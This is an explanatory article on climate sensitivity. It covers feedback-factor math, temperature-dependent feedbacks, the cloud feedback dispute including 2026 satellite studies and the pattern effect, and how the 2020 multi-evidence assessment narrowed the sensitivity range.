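In *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) acknowledged that Roe and Baker had applied a linear relationship with an uncertain slope, which removed their main concern. They also agreed that any broad, symmetric distribution of f makes the warming strongly skewed. They still doubted that f has such a distribution, or that a stays constant over 7 or 8 degrees of warming, and they argued that Roe and Baker's estimates of a left out the direct effect of temperature on radiation. Bloch-Johnson, Pierrehumbert and Abbot, in *Feedback temperature dependence determines the risk of high warming*, estimate that this effect is small, at about 0.02. Even if all the estimates omitted it, the largest would rise only to about 0.08.

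In their 2015 paper, Bloch-Johnson and his colleagues also considered a more worrying possibility, that a can be negative. Feedbacks then strengthen as the planet warms, and the extra warming strengthens them further. With an a of −0.06, an f of 0.70 gives 6.7°C of warming instead of 4.0°C, and the equation has no solution when f is above about 0.71. As with an f above 1 in the linear formula, some omitted process would eventually stop the warming, but nobody can calculate with confidence at what temperature. Bloch-Johnson and Pierrehumbert had made a related point in *On Reducing the Uncertainty of High Climate Sensitivity*. In their thought experiment, the true sensitivity loses its correlation with the linear prediction as the feedbacks become strongly positive.

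Repeating the earlier calculation with the quadratic equation shows how much this matters for measurement. The table below keeps the median warming at 3.4°C throughout, as Roe and Baker's condition roughly requires, and again counts cases without an equilibrium as more than 8°C.

| σ | Chance of more than 8°C if feedbacks weaken (a = 0.06) | If they stay constant | If they strengthen (a = −0.06) |
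|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8% | 16% | 28% |
| 0.13 | 1.5% | 6% | 18% |
| 0.10 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 0.05 | practically none | 0.003% | 0.9% |

Reducing σ shrinks the tail in every column, but much more slowly if feedbacks strengthen. At a σ of 0.13, the chance of extreme warming is either 1.5 or 18 percent, depending on the sign of a, so estimating that risk requires knowing about a as well as f. Observations of recent warming reveal little about a because, as Bloch-Johnson and colleagues explain, the planet has not yet warmed enough for the curvature to show.

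They applied the same idea to three published estimates based on observations, this time for a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Depending on the value they assumed for a, the chance of warming by more than 8°C ranged from 2 to 13 percent for one estimate, 1 to 20 percent for the second and 11 to 61 percent for the third. The lower half of each distribution hardly changed. The risk rose even when they treated positive and negative values of a as equally likely, because strengthening feedbacks add more to the tail than weakening feedbacks remove.

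Few published models behave in this extreme way, possibly because researchers discard those that do. In one experiment with many versions of a Japanese model, researchers left out the 20 percent that had not regained stability 70 years after a doubling of carbon dioxide. Another possible explanation is that the dangerous combination is physically implausible. For example, if a large loss of low clouds caused a high f, that feedback would weaken as the clouds ran out.

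Later evidence suggests that feedbacks strengthen with warming, at least on average. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Climate sensitivity increases under higher CO2 levels due to feedback temperature dependence*, compared 14 climate models at several carbon dioxide levels. In 13 of them, each doubling caused more warming at higher levels than at lower ones, and in 10 the feedbacks strengthened with temperature. In the convention used here, the average a was about −0.015, a quarter of the value in the table's last column, and individual models ranged from about −0.05 to 0.07. The results don't support the idea that weakening feedbacks generally remove the tail. They also suggest that the column for strengthening feedbacks is close to a worst case.

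### How Roe and Baker's three claims stand

The claim that positive feedbacks amplify errors is correct, and Hannart and colleagues accepted it from the start.

The claim that this produces a long upper tail is also correct if the uncertainty in f is broad and roughly symmetric. The claim is most reliable for moderately high warming. The inverse-square decline at extreme temperatures comes from the linear formula, and the real tail could be thinner or heavier depending on how feedbacks change in a hotter climate.

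Under the formula, measuring the feedbacks better does narrow the range. The width of the distribution shrinks at least in proportion to σ, and the extreme tail shrinks far faster. Roe and Baker's claim that better measurement makes little difference is right only for the chance of 4.5 to 8°C, and only until σ falls below about 0.10.

Their pessimism could still have been justified, because σ itself may be hard to reduce. In the models that Soden and Held compared, the uncertainty from clouds would have to fall from 0.12 to about 0.02 to bring the total down to 0.05. In Colman's models, the other feedbacks would leave σ at 0.085 even if clouds were understood perfectly. Combining independent lines of evidence is another way to reduce σ. Roe and Armour expected further progress on the tail to come mainly from that or from detailed comparisons of models with observations in space and time.

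## Why do scientists still dispute the cloud feedback?

Clouds are still the largest source of uncertainty in f, although satellites have observed them for more than four decades. The estimates have become more precise, but they don't all agree. In 2026 one group put the chance that clouds damp global warming at less than 0.5 percent, while another concluded that low clouds had been damping it strongly since 1979. Both groups used versions of the same statistical method. Their results conflict less than they seem to, because the first estimate is for a much warmer climate and the second is for the recent past.

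### How clouds cool and warm

Low clouds mostly cool the planet and high clouds mostly warm it because their tops differ in temperature. A cloud absorbs the thermal radiation rising from below and emits its own to space, and a warmer top emits more. The top of a low cloud is nearly as warm as the sea beneath it, so it emits almost as much as the sea would under a clear sky, and the cloud's main effect is to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The top of a high cloud is very cold and emits little. If the cloud is also thin enough to let most of the sunlight through, it warms the planet on balance. Over the whole globe, clouds cool more than they warm.

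The feedback can still be positive, because a planet that loses low cloud as it warms will warm further. Tesche, Andersen and colleagues note in *Trends and Sensitivities of Low-Cloud Cover and Top Height* that small changes in the extent or brightness of low clouds can affect the energy balance about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide.

Much of the dispute concerns stratocumulus, the sheets of low cloud that cover cool subtropical seas off Peru, Namibia and California. They form in a shallow, moist layer of air under an inversion, a layer of warmer air that acts as a lid. A warmer sea evaporates more water, and the extra turbulence draws dry air down through the lid. The moist layer deepens and the sheet breaks up into scattered cumulus, which amplifies warming. Using laser measurements from a satellite between 2006 and 2020, Tesche and his colleagues found that cloud cover in stratocumulus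 regions falls by about 3.5 percentage points for each degree that the sea warms, and rises by about 3.3 points for each degree that the inversion strengthens.

High clouds amplify warming too, because they rise as the atmosphere warms. Their tops stay at about the same temperature and so emit about as much heat as before, while the surface below emits more. The planet therefore sheds less heat than it would if the cloud tops warmed along with the surface.

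Anvils, the flat sheets of cloud that spread from the tops of tropical storms, probably shrink in a warmer climate. This lets more heat escape but also lets in more sunlight, and the two effects largely cancel. Anvils may also become thinner. Thick anvils reflect a lot of sunlight, so thinning them can cause net warming, but researchers are less sure how large this effect is.

The one mechanism here that clearly damps warming operates in colder regions, where many clouds contain both ice and supercooled water (liquid below its freezing point). Warming replaces some of the ice with liquid droplets, which are smaller and more numerous than the ice crystals and so reflect more sunlight. But a cloud that is already mostly liquid has little ice to convert, so the damping depends on how much ice the clouds contain today. Other responses in these clouds may amplify warming. Tan, Zhou and colleagues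 (2025), in *Moderate climate sensitivity due to opposing mixed-phase cloud feedbacks*, attribute a moderate climate sensitivity to such opposing effects.

### Why the models disagree

A typical global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes about 100 kilometres wide. A sheet of stratocumulus may be only a few hundred metres thick, and the eddies that sustain it are smaller still. Because the model can't simulate these motions, modellers use simplified formulas to estimate the cloud in each box from its average temperature, humidity and wind. Several formulas can reproduce today's clouds fairly well but give different cloud changes as the climate warms.

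Climate sensitivity ranges from 1.8 to 5.6°C across the models in the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi note in *Recent Cloud Controlling Factor Analyses Indicate Higher Climate Sensitivity* that this range is wider than in earlier generations of models, and they name the cloud feedback as the main cause. In the formula 1.2/(1 − f), the range corresponds to feedback factors from about 0.33 to 0.79.

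The ice in cold clouds may explain part of the rise at the upper end. *Observational constraint on a feedback from supercooled clouds reduces projected warming uncertainty* (Cesana, Ackerman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the newer models are more sensitive mainly because of a larger cloud feedback outside the tropics. Researchers have partly attributed this larger feedback to a larger share of supercooled liquid in the models' clouds.

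Models could disagree about low clouds because they predict different weather around the clouds, or because their clouds respond differently to the same weather. Tam, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Meteorological drivers of the low-cloud radiative feedback pattern effect and its uncertainty*, separated these causes in 16 models. The standard deviation of the long-run low-cloud feedback across the models was 0.34 watts per square metre per degree. It fell to 0.09 when they gave every model the same average cloud response, but was 0.36 when they gave every model the same average change in weather. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from the models' formulas for clouds. This is encouraging because satellites can observe how real clouds respond to the weather around them.

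### The iris that did not cool

Observation also played a large part in an earlier dispute. In 2001 the meteorologist Richard Lindzen and his colleagues Ming-Dah Chou and Arthur Hou proposed that tropical high clouds work like the iris of an eye. In satellite images of the western Pacific, they had found that the area of high cloud, relative to the storms that produce it, was about 22 percent smaller for each degree that the sea below was warmer. They reasoned that global warming would shrink these clouds and let more heat escape, perhaps enough to cancel the feedbacks that amplify warming.

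Critics disputed the correlation, which they attributed partly to clouds far from any storm. Others measured the radiation from the clouds directly and found that Lindzen's group had underestimated how much sunlight the clouds reflect. If the cloud cover shrank, more heat would therefore escape, but a lot of extra sunlight would also get in.

An earlier satellite study by Wilson Kemsley and colleagues supports half of the proposal. It indicates that high clouds shrink with warming, and by more than most climate models predict. This is probably because the air at their level becomes more stable, which weakens the outflow from storms. But the study also found that the extra heat lost nearly balances the extra sunlight absorbed, so the shrinkage does not slow warming much. Many models reach a similar total only because they underestimate both effects and the errors cancel.

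### Learning from the weather

Most recent estimates come from cloud-controlling-factor analysis, which uses ordinary variations in the weather to predict how clouds will respond to climate change. The controlling factors are the conditions around a cloud that influence it. For low clouds, researchers usually choose six: sea surface temperature, the strength of the temperature inversion, the humidity of the air about three kilometres up, how fast that air rises or sinks, the wind speed near the surface, and the flow of air from warmer or colder water.

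1. For each patch of the globe, researchers take monthly satellite measurements of how much the clouds change the energy balance. They subtract the normal seasonal cycle, so that an unusually cloudy July counts as unusual for July.
2. They fit an equation that relates these departures to departures in the controlling factors. The result is a set of sensitivities, such as the extra sunlight absorbed when the sea is one degree warmer and everything else is the same.
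3. They take from climate models how much each factor would change per degree of global warming, usually from simulations that abruptly quadruple carbon dioxide.
4. They multiply each sensitivity by the change in its factor, add the products, and average over the globe.

In short,

cloud feedback = sum over all factors of (sensitivity to the factor × change in the factor per degree of global warming)

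Suppose a patch of stratocumulus has the sensitivities that Tesche and his colleagues found. If the sea there warms by one degree and the inversion keeps its strength, cloud cover falls by 3.5 points. If the inversion also strengthens by half a degree, cover falls by only about 1.9 points.

The fitting is difficult. Wilson Kemsley and her colleagues relate the low clouds in each patch to six factors in that patch and in each of the 24 around it. They have about 20 years of monthly data to separate these 150 possible influences. They use ridge regression, a method that keeps the fitted sensitivities close to zero unless the data clearly support larger values. Including the surroundings affects the result. A 2021 analysis of low clouds that used only local weather found a weaker feedback than a 2024 analysis that included a wider area.

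The inference assumes that clouds will respond to a warm century as they do to a warm month, even in climates warmer than any on record. Satellites cannot test this directly, but there is a good physical argument for it. Low clouds adjust to their surroundings within hours or days, so it should make little difference whether a natural fluctuation or carbon dioxide warmed the sea. Researchers also test the assumption in climate models. They estimate the sensitivities from a model's simulation of recent decades, use them to predict its cloud feedback under quadrupled carbon dioxide, and compare the prediction with the feedback the model simulates. Across 16 models, Wilson Kemsley and her colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the predicted and simulated feedbacks.

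This is good evidence that the method works in models, but real clouds could depend on something that both the models and the list of factors omit. The method fails in at least one case. Carbon dioxide dries the lower air and weakens the cooling at cloud tops even before the surface warms, and theory and models indicate that this reduces low cloud. Ceppi, Wilson Kemsley and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging low-cloud feedback and adjustment in global satellite observations*, found that the method instead predicts a slight increase, possibly because the usual factors don't include the thermal radiation reaching the clouds from above. They had to use models to estimate this direct effect of carbon dioxide on low cloud.

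### The findings of 2026

In 2021 Paulo Ceppi and Peer Nowack used the method to estimate the total cloud feedback at 0.43 watts per square metre per degree. They put the chance of a negative value below 2.5 percent, according to Tandon (2021), in *Clouds study finds that low climate sensitivity is 'extremely unlikely'*. Two studies from 2026 extend that result, and a third, *A reconciled satellite record reveals a negative low cloud feedback* (Cesana and Arouf, 2026), challenges it.

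| Study | What it estimates | Data and period | Region | Feedback (watts per square metre per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson Kemsley and colleagues | All clouds, under quadrupled CO₂ | MODIS satellite instruments, 2002–2023 | 60°S to 60°N, scaled to the globe | +0.64 ± 0.32 |
| Ceppi and colleagues | Low clouds, response to recent warming | CERES satellite instruments, 2003–2024 | 60°S to 60°N, scaled to the globe | +0.39 |
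| Cesana and Arouf | Low clouds, over the historical record | Combined satellite and weather records, 46 years from 1979 | Cloud trend given for the tropics | −0.79 |

The first estimate in the table combines separate analyses of low clouds (0.46 ± 0.16) and high clouds (0.12 ± 0.24), both given as 90 percent ranges. The total isn't exactly the sum of the two, because Wilson Kemsley and her colleagues calibrated the total against the models separately. The range is wider for high clouds, so low clouds are no longer the larger source of error in this estimate. Converted into a feedback factor, the total is 0.19 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, half the spread that Roe and Baker took from Soden and Held's models. If the estimate is right, σ has shrunk, but the central value has also risen, which offsets the effect of the smaller σ on the range of climate sensitivity.

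Low clouds have declined since 2003, adding 0.22 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight per decade, half as much as the growth in the Earth's energy imbalance. Ceppi and his colleagues attribute 40 percent of the decline to cloud feedback, about 21 percent to the direct effect of greenhouse gases on clouds (which counts as part of the forcing), 14 percent to falling sulphate pollution and 3 percent to natural variability. The remaining 23 percent is unexplained.

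This attribution is indirect because it relies on climate models. Ceppi and his colleagues took the average change in weather across 30 models as the part due to human-caused warming and counted the rest of the observed change as natural. They warn that models may get the human-caused part of the pattern wrong. The small contribution from natural variability is also uncertain, at 0.01 watts per square metre per decade, give or take 0.08. Their low-cloud feedback of 0.39 is close to the 0.46 in the other study, but this agreement is only modest support for either result because the two teams share several members and much of their method.

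The role of pollution is uncertain too. Particles in the air help cloud droplets form, so cleaner air should mean fewer or dimmer clouds. Earlier studies attributed about half of the increase in absorbed sunlight to cleaner air. In *Negligible contribution from aerosols to recent trends in Earth's energy imbalance*, Park and Soden found almost no net effect, because particles from wildfires and volcanoes in the Southern Hemisphere had offset the decline in pollution in the north.

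Some scientists think the recent decline shows a much stronger feedback. In *Large Cloud Feedback Confirms High Climate Sensitivity* (2025), Hansen and Kharecha argue that the Earth has darkened so much in 25 years of precise satellite data that clouds must be the main cause, and that most of the cloud change is feedback. The analysis by Ceppi and his colleagues gives two reasons for doubt. Low clouds supplied only about a quarter of the increase in absorbed sunlight, and the rest came from other clouds, ice and snow, water vapour and changes in forcing. On average, climate models given the observed sea temperatures also reproduce the low-cloud trend without an unusually strong feedback. In *How declining cloudiness is accelerating global warming* (2026), Ceppi calls this reassuring, because existing projections already include the effect. A separate analysis, *Recent cloud trends and extremes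 reaffirm moderate climate sensitivity*, also concludes that the observations don't imply a stronger feedback than expected. Neither result explains why the total energy imbalance seems to have grown faster than in most models, so Hansen and Kharecha could still be right that the models miss something, even if it isn't in the low clouds.

Cesana and Arouf reached the opposite conclusion from a longer record. They fitted the relation between tropical low clouds and the weather, then used it to reconstruct cloud cover back to 1979. In their reconstruction, cover grew by 0.18 percent per decade as the planet warmed, mostly in stratocumulus. The usual estimate of the low-cloud feedback is about +0.4. If it were instead −0.79 as a global average, and stayed there indefinitely, λ would rise from about 1.2 to 2.4 and climate sensitivity would halve to about 1.7°C. If −0.79 were only a tropical average,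 it would count for about half as much, because the tropics cover about half of the globe. Cesana and Arouf conclude only that a lower sensitivity would be more likely if the relationship persists. Their paper appeared in mid-2026 and seems to have drawn no published reply by early December.

### The pattern effect

The relationship may not persist, because the ocean has warmed unevenly. Since about 1980, the western tropical Pacific has warmed quickly, while parts of the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed little or cooled. Storms over the western Pacific carry heat high into the atmosphere, where it spreads across the tropics. As a result, the air above the inversion in the east has warmed more than the sea below. This strengthens the inversion and helps stratocumulus grow.

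With the same sensitivities as before, suppose that the sea off Peru warms by 0.2 degrees and the inversion strengthens by 0.5 degrees. The warmer sea removes 0.7 points of cloud cover and the stronger inversion adds about 1.7, so cover grows by about one point. If the eastern ocean later catches up and the inversion weakens, the added cloud disappears. The feedback changes sign even though the clouds are as sensitive to sea temperature and the inversion as before. This dependence of feedbacks on where the ocean warms is called the pattern effect.

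Tam and colleagues calculated how large it is for low clouds over the sea. Each figure below is an average over 16 models, in watts per square metre per degree. The last column replaces the models' cloud responses with responses learned from four satellite products, as tabulated in the preprint of their paper.

| Pattern of warming | Feedback with the models' clouds | Feedback with cloud responses from satellites |
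|---|---|---|
| Sea temperatures observed in 1982–2008 | −0.37 | −0.95 to −0.23 |
| The models' own oceans, 1982–2008 | −0.04 | −0.27 to +0.23 |
| First 20 years after CO₂ quadruples | +0.13 | +0.02 to +0.33 |
| The following 130 years | +0.29 | +0.35 to +0.58 |

The feedback is negative under the observed pattern and positive in the long run, and almost all of the difference comes from the inversion. Cesana and Arouf's −0.79 lies within the satellite range for the past, and Wilson Kemsley and her colleagues' 0.46 for low clouds lies within the range for the distant future. The pattern effect shifts the feedback by 0.8 to 1.3, depending on the satellite product, so it could account for most or all of the 1.25 gap between the two estimates. The comparison is rough because the studies average over different areas and periods, but it shows that a strongly negative feedback in the record is compatible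 with a positive one later.

The findings about recent trends also conflict less than they appear to. The decline that Ceppi and his colleagues studied began in 2003 and was largest over the northern oceans, Europe, the southeast Indian Ocean and the South Atlantic. In the tropical southeast Pacific, low clouds reflected more sunlight over the same period, as Cesana and Arouf's account would predict. But Singer and Hadas, in a manuscript on regional trends in the energy imbalance, found that clouds in stratocumulus regions like this one have, as a group, let in much more sunlight this century.

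### Will the pattern last?

Whether the past feedback is a guide to the future depends on why the eastern Pacific has warmed so little. The pattern should eventually reverse if natural variability caused it, or fade as the air becomes cleaner if pollution did. It might last for many decades if it is part of the ocean's response to greenhouse gases, for example because deep, cold water keeps welling up in the east. Tam and her colleagues list these possibilities, along with influences from the Southern Ocean and errors in the temperature record, and describe the question as open.

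Climate models can't easily settle it, because they generally fail to reproduce the observed pattern when they simulate their own oceans. This is why the first two rows of the table differ. Yet the third step of cloud-controlling-factor analysis takes the future pattern from the same models. Wilson Kemsley and her colleagues' confidence that the feedback is positive therefore depends on the eastern Pacific eventually warming roughly as the models predict. Their error range accounts for differences among the models, but not for an error that all the models share.

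Cesana and Arouf also report that the models that best match the observed low clouds and their trends have the strongest positive feedback under quadrupled carbon dioxide, and the highest climate sensitivity. This complicates the case for low sensitivity. They call the result counterintuitive, but the pattern effect suggests an explanation. If a model's clouds respond strongly to their surroundings, it will gain a lot of cloud while the inversion strengthens and lose a lot once the eastern ocean warms. The figures from Tam and her colleagues are consistent with this. Averaged over the four products, the satellite-based responses give −0.60 for the past and +0.44 for the long run, both further from zero than the models' own values. The growth of tropical low clouds since 1979 could therefore indicate high sensitivity if the pattern reverses, or low sensitivity if it lasts.

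Observations are weakest on the points that matter most to the dispute. Ceppi and his colleagues compared five records of inversion strength for 2003 to 2024 and found that some show a global increase and others a decrease. Cesana and Arouf's reconstruction closely matches observed variations in cloud cover, with a correlation of 0.93, but matching year-to-year changes does little to rule out a slow drift in the weather records used for the earlier decades. The satellite laser avoids some of the difficulty of identifying low clouds from above, but it malfunctioned over a region of weak magnetic field around South America and the South Atlantic, so Tesche and his colleagues had to leave out the trends for the stratocumulus off Peru and Namibia.

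## How did the 2020 assessment narrow the range?

The range narrowed mainly because researchers combined several uncertain lines of evidence, none of which was precise enough to narrow it alone. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) estimated a two-in-three chance that climate sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C, a span less than half as wide as the IPCC's 2013 range. The work grew out of a 2015 workshop at Ringberg Castle in Germany, held under the World Climate Research Programme, and took 25 researchers five years. Sherwood and Forest describe the paper as the first Bayesian analysis to include all the major sources of evidence: how feedback processes work, how much the world has warmed since the 1800s, and how climates of the distant past differed from today's.

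The assessment estimates a close proxy for climate sensitivity, called S. A climate model takes more than 1,000 simulated years to reach equilibrium, so modellers usually quadruple carbon dioxide at once and run the model for 150 years. They plot the remaining energy imbalance against the warming, fit a line, and extend it to the point where the imbalance would be zero. S is half the warming at that point, because quadrupling is two doublings. In models run long enough to compare the two, the equilibrium warming from one doubling is on average only 6 percent larger than S.

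### Multiplying likelihoods

The method starts by asking how probable the evidence would be if λ had a particular value. The answer, worked out for every possible λ, is called the likelihood. Values of λ that would rarely have produced what scientists observe get a low likelihood. Bayes's theorem then combines the likelihoods with the prior:

probability of λ given all the evidence ∝ prior × likelihood from processes × likelihood from recent warming × likelihood from past climates

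Multiplying the likelihoods from different lines of evidence is valid only if their errors are independent. Sherwood and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer whose readings have a standard error of 2°C. If the thermometer and an infrared sensor with the same standard error both measure some water at 1.5°C, the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.4°C. Taking a second reading with the first thermometer adds nothing, because it will repeat the same error. How much a second thermometer from the same manufacturer would help depends on why such thermometers go wrong.

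The lines of evidence can narrow the range even when they give different answers. If one showed that sensitivity is above 3°C and another that it is between 0 and 4°C, they would look very different on a graph, but together they would place it between 3 and 4°C.

### What combination does to the tail

Suppose there are several independent estimates of f, each a bell curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, as in Roe and Baker's illustration. Multiplying bell curves adds up their precisions, where precision means one divided by the square of the standard deviation:

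1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + 1/σ₃²

Combining two equally good estimates therefore divides σ by the square root of 2, and combining three divides it by the square root of 3. Converting each combined curve into warming with 1.2/(1 − f) gives the following results.

| Independent estimates | Combined σ | Middle 66% of the distribution | Chance of more than 4.5°C | Chance of more than 8°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
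| 1 | 0.130 | 2.5 to 5.3°C | 26% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.092 | 2.7 to 4.6°C | 18% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.075 | 2.8 to 4.3°C | 13% | 0.4% |

No measurement is more precise in the third row than in the first, but the chance of exceeding 4.5°C has halved and the chance of exceeding 8°C has fallen by a factor of about 16.

Shared errors undo much of this narrowing. If half of the squared error in each estimate comes from a mistake common to all of them, three estimates bring σ down only to 0.106, which leaves a 22 percent chance of more than 4.5°C and a 3 percent chance of more than 8°C. Treating the estimates as independent would put the chance of more than 8°C at 0.4 percent, about eight times too low. More estimates of the same kind would hardly help, because averaging cannot remove the shared error. Even an unlimited number would be no better than two independent ones. If all of the error is shared, the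 first row of the table applies however many estimates there are.

### Feedback processes

For the first line of evidence, Sherwood and colleagues estimated each feedback separately, using satellite data, theory, global climate models and detailed simulations of clouds. They then added the estimates to get λ, in watts per square metre per degree.

| Process | Contribution to λ | Standard deviation |
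|---|---|---|
| Extra radiation from a warmer planet | +3.20 | 0.10 |
| Water vapour with lapse rate | −1.15 | 0.15 |
| Snow and ice | −0.30 | 0.15 |
| Clouds | −0.45 | 0.33 |
| Stratosphere | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Changes in atmospheric composition | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.30 | 0.44 |

Clouds contribute 55 percent of the squared uncertainty. The cloud feedback is a sum over six kinds of cloud, from tropical low clouds, which amplify warming by 0.25, to anvils, which damp it by 0.20. Several of the standard deviations rest on judgement. For example, the published studies implied 0.11 for tropical low clouds, but the assessment raised this to 0.16 because weather and small-scale simulations are an imperfect guide to climate change.

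With a forcing of 4.0 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide, these figures imply a median S of 3.1°C and a 66 percent range of 2.3 to 4.6°C. Low values of S are harder to reach than high ones because they require a larger shift in λ. An S of 2°C requires a λ of 2.0, which is 0.7 above the central estimate. If the other entries in the table are right, clouds would then have to damp warming instead of amplifying it. An S of 4.5°C requires a λ of 0.89, which is only 0.41 below the central estimate.

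A list of feedbacks may leave one out. To check for this, the 2020 assessment compared its total with satellite measurements of how much more energy the Earth loses in warm years than in cool ones. These measurements include the effect of every fast feedback, whether or not anyone has identified it. The better studies gave a λ of 1.13 to 1.25, close to the total in the table. But the result depends heavily on the years chosen, which weakens the check. One group obtained 1.18 for 2001 to 2013 and 0.27 for 2001 to 2015. The assessment judged that the risk of a missing feedback, which would widen its estimate, roughly cancelled the support from the satellites, which would narrow it.

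The 2020 assessment also left emergent constraints, another popular kind of evidence, out of its main calculation. An emergent constraint is a correlation, across climate models, between climate sensitivity and something scientists can observe today, such as the humidity of tropical air. The assessment collected 17 of these, which pointed to sensitivities between 2.8 and 4.2°C. But researchers had already tested five older constraints on a newer generation of models, and four had lost all predictive skill. Including the 17 would have raised the final range by only about 0.1°C.

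### Warming since the 1800s

Between 1861–1880 and 2006–2018 the world warmed by about 1.03°C, and the energy imbalance grew by about 0.6 watts per square metre. The forcing behind this is much less certain, with a central estimate of 1.83 watts per square metre and a 5–95% range from −0.03 to 2.71, because pollution particles may have offset anything from a small part to nearly all of the warming influence of greenhouse gases. As in Roe and Armour's calculation, estimating sensitivity involves dividing by the net forcing, so sensitivity could be very high if that forcing was tiny.

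Research had made this line of evidence less precise. The same calculation gives a 5–95% range of 1.7 to 5.1°C with the estimates of the particles' effect from the IPCC's 2013 report, and 1.9 to 14.4°C with the newer, more cautious estimates. Narrower estimates existed, but some of them came from calculating how much cooling would reconcile models with the observed warming. Using those to infer sensitivity from the same warming would have been circular, so the 2020 assessment used estimates built up from the physics of particles and clouds.

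They also corrected for the pattern effect, which they thought had held warming back. The correction lowers λ by 0.5, with a 5–95% range of 0 to 1.0, and raises the best-fitting sensitivity from 2.5 to 3.8°C. It also leaves the upper end still less constrained, and they treat even 20°C as compatible with this evidence alone.

Observed warming constrains the lower end of the range. The planet has already warmed by about 1°C, the forcing responsible was almost certainly smaller than that of doubled carbon dioxide, and the ocean is still responding. These facts are nearly impossible to reconcile with a sensitivity below about 1.2°C and very hard to reconcile with one of 1.5°C. Even a sensitivity just under 2°C would require pollution to have had almost no cooling effect, or a weak cooling effect together with a smaller pattern effect than expected.

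### Past climates

At the peak of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the planet was 5°C colder than before industrialisation, give or take 1°C. The drop in carbon dioxide, measured from air bubbles in Antarctic ice, accounts for a forcing of −2.27 watts per square metre. The ice sheets, which reflected sunlight, add −3.2. Changes in vegetation add −1.1, dust −1.0, methane −0.57 and nitrous oxide −0.28. The total is about −8.4, with a standard deviation of 2. If 8.4 watts changed the temperature by 5°C, 4 watts would change it by about 2.4°C.

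That sum treats the ice sheets as an outside influence because S measures only what happens within a century or two, and the ice sheets act as a feedback over millennia. The sum also assumes that feedbacks were as strong in the ice age as they are now. Several studies suggest that the cold climate was more stable than today's, so the assessment added a quadratic term like the one Zaliapin and Ghil used, equivalent to an *a* of about −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With this term, the best fit stays close to 2.5°C, but high values fit more easily.

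High values of S are still hard to reconcile with the ice age. Suppose that S is 6°C. Lower carbon dioxide would then have cooled the planet by about 4°C. Even if the ice age was 7°C colder, at the edge of the published estimates, everything else could have contributed only 3°C of cooling. That corresponds to a forcing of about −2 watts per square metre, less than half the size of researchers' estimates. Sherwood and colleagues regard this as the strongest evidence against a sensitivity above 4.5°C. The ice age is also evidence against very low values. If S were 1°C and the cooling only 3°C, the forcing from the ice sheets would have to be about −8 watts per square metre, at least twice the usual estimates.

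Between 3.3 and 3.0 million years ago, during the Pliocene, the planet was about 3°C warmer than before industrialisation, with roughly 375 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air compared with 284 in 1850. After allowing for other gases and for the slow retreat of ice and spread of vegetation, the best fit for climate sensitivity is 3.2°C. There are no air bubbles from that time to measure, so chemists infer the carbon dioxide concentration from boron in fossil shells. If the concentration was only 350 parts per million, a warming of 3°C would point to a sensitivity of about 6.5°C.

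The ice age and the Pliocene complement each other because their main uncertainties differ. For the ice age it is the size of the ice sheets' effect, and for the Pliocene it is the composition of the air. The assessment also analysed the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a sudden warming 56 million years ago, which fitted a sensitivity of around 2°C. It left this period out of the main result because there was no good basis for estimating how feedbacks behaved in such a different world, and because the period's temperature and carbon dioxide records probably share errors with those for the Pliocene.

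### The combined result

Multiplying everything together gives a median of 3.1°C. The table shows how the ranges change without some of the evidence, or with all of it and a different prior.

| Calculation | 66% range | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 2.3 to 4.7°C |
| Without feedback processes | 2.4 to 4.1°C | 2.0 to 5.2°C |
| Without warming since the 1800s | 2.3 to 3.7°C | 2.0 to 4.6°C |
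| Without the ice age | 2.6 to 4.1°C | 2.3 to 5.1°C |
| Without the Pliocene | 2.5 to 4.0°C | 2.2 to 5.1°C |
| Without either past climate | 2.6 to 4.6°C | 2.2 to 6.4°C |
| All evidence, with every sensitivity equally likely beforehand | 2.8 to 4.5°C | 2.4 to 5.7°C |

Leaving out any one line of evidence does not move the 66 percent range far, but leaving out both past climates, the ice age and the Pliocene, does. The ice age matters most for the upper end, yet leaving it out raises the 95th percentile only to 5.1°C because the Pliocene evidence partly makes up for the loss. Leaving out both raises it to 6.4°C. The recent warming does not help limit high values, and the upper end falls slightly without it.

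The 2020 assessment used these tests to set wider bounds for readers who distrust some of its choices: 2.3 to 4.5°C for the 66 percent range and 2.0 to 5.7°C for the 5–95% range. These bounds cover the results of making any one of four changes: leaving out the evidence from recent warming, the ice age or the Pliocene, or changing the prior. They also contain the ranges in the table for leaving out all process evidence, a case the assessment considered too extreme to be plausible. Leaving out both the ice age and the Pliocene would push the upper ends of the ranges beyond the bounds. Another test replaced many of the bell curves with fatter-tailed ones to allow for surprises, and the 5–95% range widened only to between 2.2 and 4.9°C.

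The cautious version of the 66 percent range has the same top as the IPCC's 1.5 to 4.5°C but a much higher bottom, so Sherwood and colleagues credit the narrowing almost entirely to the lower end. Values below 1.5°C now have negligible probability, while the chance of exceeding 4.5°C is 7 percent in the main calculation and up to 18 percent in the tests. For sensitivity to be 1.5°C, clouds would have to damp warming, either pollution must have barely cooled the planet or the ocean's warming must stay far more uneven than expected, and both past climates must have differed from today's by less than the evidence indicates. Each of these three conditions is improbable, and all would have to hold. A sensitivity above 4.5°C also requires several unlikely conditions, but less extreme ones.

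### Do the lines share errors?

Climate models help to interpret all three lines of evidence, so a flaw shared by the models could enter the calculation more than once. Modellers also know how much the world has warmed, and may have discarded versions of their models that disagreed with it. The estimate from processes would then partly repeat the estimate from recent warming. To guard against this, the assessment used observations or detailed cloud simulations as well as global models for each important feedback, and did not use the models' own climate sensitivities.

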